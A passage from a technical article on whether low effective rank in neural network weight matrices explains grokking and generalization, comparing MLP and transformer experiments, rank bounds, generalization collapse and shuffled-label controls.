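At $p=2$ this count is the stable rank, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the exact rank. For the earlier example with two singular values of 4 and six of 0.5, the count is 2.1 at $p=2$, 2.8 at $p=1$ and 8 in the limit. A larger $p$ gives a smaller count, but the bound then depends more on the product of the layers' largest singular values. The theorem holds for every $p$ at once, so one can choose the $p$ that gives the best bound.

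The bound is too loose to explain grokking. For a two-layer MLP of width 128 and rank 13, $wrL^2$ is 6,656, about twice the 3,293 training cells that Mehendale and Chopra used. At the actual rank of their MLP, it is nearly 60,000, yet that network generalizes perfectly. The theorem does not cover transformers. It also guarantees only that the generalization gap is small when the rank is low enough, so a high rank does not imply a large gap.

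### Networks that lose rank and fail

A small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't make a network useful either, since a network that gets 1% of both sets right has no gap. Mehendale and Chopra's cross-entropy MLPs failed this way under too much weight decay. At decays of 0.3 and 1.0, $W_1$ ended with an effective rank of 1.0 in all ten runs, and test accuracy was 1.0%.

For this MLP, a first layer of rank one guarantees failure. If $W_1=\sigma uv^{\top}$, every input $x$ produces hidden values along the same direction $u$, and squaring them gives

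$$\sigma^2\,(v\cdot x)^2\,(u_1^2,\,u_2^2,\,\dots,\,u_{128}^2).$$

Only the non-negative factor $(v\cdot x)^2$ depends on the input. The output layer therefore produces the same 97 scores for every input, up to this factor, and the same answer always has the highest score. That answer is correct in one of every 97 cells of the table, or 1.03%. A network like this can't even memorize, so its failure shows only that the rank can be too low for the task.

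The nuclear-norm penalty produced a similar failure in the squared-error MLP at a strength of $3\times10^{-7}$. At $10^{-6}$, test accuracy was also only 1.1%, but effective rank was 110.8. Mehendale and Chopra suspect that the stronger penalty left the weights tiny and unstructured, although they did not inspect them. Effective rank ignores scale, so a matrix that has shrunk almost to zero can still have a high effective rank.

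Networks that fit their training data can also have low rank in one part of the network without generalizing. Fifteen of the 20 transformers with a rank-capped embedding failed to grok in the time available. The rank of a network's activations can also collapse without the network grokking.

The seven ordinary transformers that memorized without grokking are a better test, because nothing forced their rank down. The table compares them with the runs that grokked. It shows the fall in the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$ only after step 4,000, to exclude the decay of the initial random weights.

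| Runs | Weight decay | Initial weights left at step 4,000 | Fall in effective rank | Fastest fall per 1,000 steps | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 that grokked | 1.0 | 2% | 60% | 10.4 | at least 95% |
| 1 that did not | 1.0 | 2% | 15% | 4.0 | 8.2% |
| 3 that did not | 0.3 | 30% | 17–19% | 4.3–4.6 | 9.1–13.2% |
| 3 that did not | 0.1 | 67% | 22–23% | 2.1–2.3 | 1.8–4.3% |

Memorizing networks clearly lose some rank. But the step-4,000 cut-off doesn't work for the six runs with weaker weight decay, because much of their random starting matrix still remained then and kept fading afterward. This probably explains why the runs with the weakest decay lost the most rank. The fairest comparison is therefore with the single failed run at a decay of 1.0, which lost 15%.

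That run may just have been late to grok. The number of directions carrying 99% of the squared size of $W_{\rm in}$ fell from 86 at step 12,500 to 78 at step 20,000 and 68 at step 25,000, when training stopped. By then the network's test accuracy was eight times chance. In the runs that grokked, the rank began its main fall about 1,900 steps before the onset on average, so this network could have been close to its transition. Longer training would show whether a transformer can memorize indefinitely and keep a high rank.

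### Losing generalization after grokking

A network can also grok and later get worse. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer ReLU MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, although their follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, describes the fall as a return to chance.

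They summarized each layer's spectrum by the exponent $\alpha$ of its upper tail, where the density of eigenvalues of size $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. The eigenvalues here are the squared singular values up to a constant factor. A smaller $\alpha$ means that a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest.

| Stage | Step | $\alpha$, first layer | $\alpha$, second layer | Average |
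|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | about 100,000 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Best test accuracy | about 1 million | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| After the collapse | about 10 million | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

In an ideal power-law tail, the largest tenth of the eigenvalues carries 22% of the total when $\alpha$ is 4.0 and 34% when it is 2.9. At 2 or below, a few of the largest eigenvalues dominate the total. As the exponent fell, the strongest directions took a growing share, both while the network learned to generalize and later while it lost that ability. The exponent describes only the tail of the spectrum, so it is not an effective rank.

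Prakash and Martin's theory predicts the best generalization at an exponent $\alpha$ of 2 and overfitting below it. The values after the collapse fit this account, but the average at peak accuracy was 2.9, not especially close to 2. The follow-up also trained a transformer on modular addition until it lost its test accuracy. In the transformer, $\alpha$ rose during the collapse instead of falling as it did in the other network, although the fits were less reliable because the power law covered the whole spectrum.

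Their main warning sign comes from a different test. They randomly shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and compare the eigenvalues with those expected from a random matrix. Around the time of the collapse, some eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix were still far above the expected range. Since shuffling preserves only the values of the entries, these outliers must come from unusual values, such as a few very large weights, rather than from an orderly structure like the periodic waves. Such an outlier can lower the effective rank without making the solution simpler.

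With weight decay, the digit network had fewer outliers, and its test accuracy dipped slightly and then levelled off. This fits the idea that unchecked growth of some weights causes the collapse, but weight decay has many other effects. A more direct test would be to remove the outliers from a collapsed network and measure its test accuracy.

Test accuracy fell much less in Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs trained on multiplication, which did use weight decay. The average went from 100.0% at step 30,000 to 99.7% at step 100,000, during the late fall in effective rank.

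### Generalizing at nearly full rank

The squared-error MLP is the clearest evidence that generalization does not require low rank. It reached 100% test accuracy with an effective rank of about 115 out of 128, close to its value before training. It does use nearly all these directions, because keeping almost every frequency lowers its loss. The table lists several versions of this MLP, all with squared hidden units.

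| Network | Effective rank of $W_1$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, before training | 114.6 | chance |
| Squared error, step 20,000 | 114.4 | 100% |
| Squared error, weight decay 0.1, end | 116.7 | 100% |
| Squared error, shuffled labels, end | 113.7 | no rule to learn |
| Squared error, nuclear-norm penalty $10^{-6}$, end | 110.8 | 1.1% |
| Cross-entropy, weight decay 0.01, end | 71.1 | at least 95% |
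| Cross-entropy, weight decay 0.3 or more, end | 1.0 | 1.0% |

No threshold on effective rank separates the networks that generalize from those that don't. The successful ones have effective ranks from 71 to 117, and the failures fall either below that range or within it.

The high rank at the transition does not depend on the squared units. Mehendale and Chopra also trained squared-error MLPs with ReLU units and with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. The effective ranks of these networks ended near 80 after falling 14–17% late in training, so they must have peaked at about 95 after the onset.

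These networks generalized with high rank, but that doesn't show that high rank helps. The same MLP reached 99.5% test accuracy when Mehendale and Chopra capped $W_1$ at rank 32. The counterexamples are also limited to MLPs. All 29 transformers that grokked lost much of the rank of $W_{\rm in}$, although in Guerrero's experiment a transformer grokked while its query and key matrices kept their rank.

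### Where rank does separate the two

Differences in rank can be large within one architecture and training setup. The next table gives the number of singular directions that carry 99% of each matrix's squared size at the end of training. It compares the average for the 14 transformers that grokked in Mehendale and Chopra's first batch with the range for the seven that did not.

| Matrix | Grokked | Did not grok |
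|---|---|---|
| $W_{\rm in}$ | 18 | 68–84 |
| $W_{\rm out}$ | 12 | 61–79 |
| $W_U$ (unembedding) | 24 | 62–73 |
| $W_O$ | 21 | 42–52 |
| $W_E$ (embedding) | 30 | 34–44 |
| $W_V$ | 24 | 30–31 |
| $W_K$ | 4 | 4–19 |
| $W_Q$ | 4 | 4 |

The matrices in and after the MLP block separate the two groups by a wide margin. The query matrix doesn't separate them at all, and the embedding barely does, since the standard deviation among the grokked runs was 4 directions. Someone who measured only the embedding could easily miss the difference.

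The earlier comparison at fixed steps showed that training time does not explain the gap. However, networks that grokked later also had high counts. At step 10,000 they averaged 77 directions of $W_{\rm in}$, compared with 84 for the failed run with the same weight decay. A high count in this transformer suggests that it has not generalized yet, but gives little indication of whether it will.

A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorizing them, and the theorem of Ledent and colleagues suggests that this should require a high rank. If a network fits many shuffled labels with wide margins, its generalization gap must be large. The theorem would guarantee a small gap if the rank were low enough, so the rank must be higher than that.

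Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for 300 epochs, once with the true labels and once with random ones. It reached zero training error both times. As expected, the middle layers had low rank with the true labels and much higher rank with the random ones. Networks fit random labels only late in training, so a falling learning rate could have affected the two cases differently, and they
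used a constant one for this reason.

They suggest that the images in each true class share structure, which shows up in the weights. The experiment can't separate the effect of this structure from that of generalization, because the two networks had different things to learn. It would help to test a network that fits the true labels of too few images to generalize well. If its rank were also low, the rank would reflect the structure of the labels more than the network's success on new images.

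The same comparison is much less clear in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP. The effective rank of $W_1$ fell by 1.1% with shuffled labels and by 10.5% with true labels. But it fell by only 0.5% in the networks trained on true labels with weight decay of 0.1, and these still generalized perfectly. The shuffled-label networks also never fitted all their data. They passed 90% training accuracy around step 7,300 and ended at 84%, so they are an imperfect example of memorization.

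### Reading the rank without test data

Without test data, the rank helps show whether a network has generalized only when compared with the ranks of similar networks. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, about 20 directions in $W_{\rm in}$ late in training would be good evidence of generalization, because their memorizing networks never came close to a rank that low. The same number in another architecture could be very weak evidence. In their squared-error MLP, even an effective rank of 115 would be no reason to suspect memorization.

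A change in the spectrum is a poor predictor of grokking by itself. Mehendale and Chopra tested a detector that triggers when the concentration of $W_{\rm in}$'s spectrum rises three standard deviations above its average over the first 5,000 steps. It triggered before the onset of grokking in all 14 transformers that grokked, with a median lead of 1,625 steps, but it also triggered in all seven that did not. Extending the baseline to 10,000 steps reduced the false alarms to three of seven, but five of the 14 had already grokked by then. In the MLP, effective rank usually changed only after the onset, too late to predict it.

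When a network has already trained on every available example, a natural control is a second network trained on the same inputs with shuffled labels. Both need the same architecture, weight decay, optimizer settings and number of steps, and the ranks compared should come from the same matrix. Each also needs several random starts to show how much the rank varies by chance. If the real network has a much lower rank than the shuffled one, it has probably found structure that many examples share. The comparison doesn't measure the network's accuracy, and it can't rule out a late collapse like the one in the digit network. An untrained network is also a useful baseline. The squared-error MLP started with an effective rank of 114.6 and had one of about 116 at the onset of grokking, so learning to generalize had not lowered its rank by then.

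Recording the norm and the individual singular values would show whether a matrix has shrunk toward zero or has one singular value far larger than the rest. The output count also checks whether the weak directions affect the network's outputs. It needs inputs but no labels, because it compares the outputs before and after truncation. In the finished squared-error MLP, the count was 127 on both training and test inputs.

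If the network hasn't been trained yet, it is usually better to plan to test it on a few held-out examples than to interpret the rank. Setting aside 28 of the transformer's 2,822 training cells would hardly affect training. A network guessing at random would probably get none of them right, and one with 95% accuracy would get about 27.
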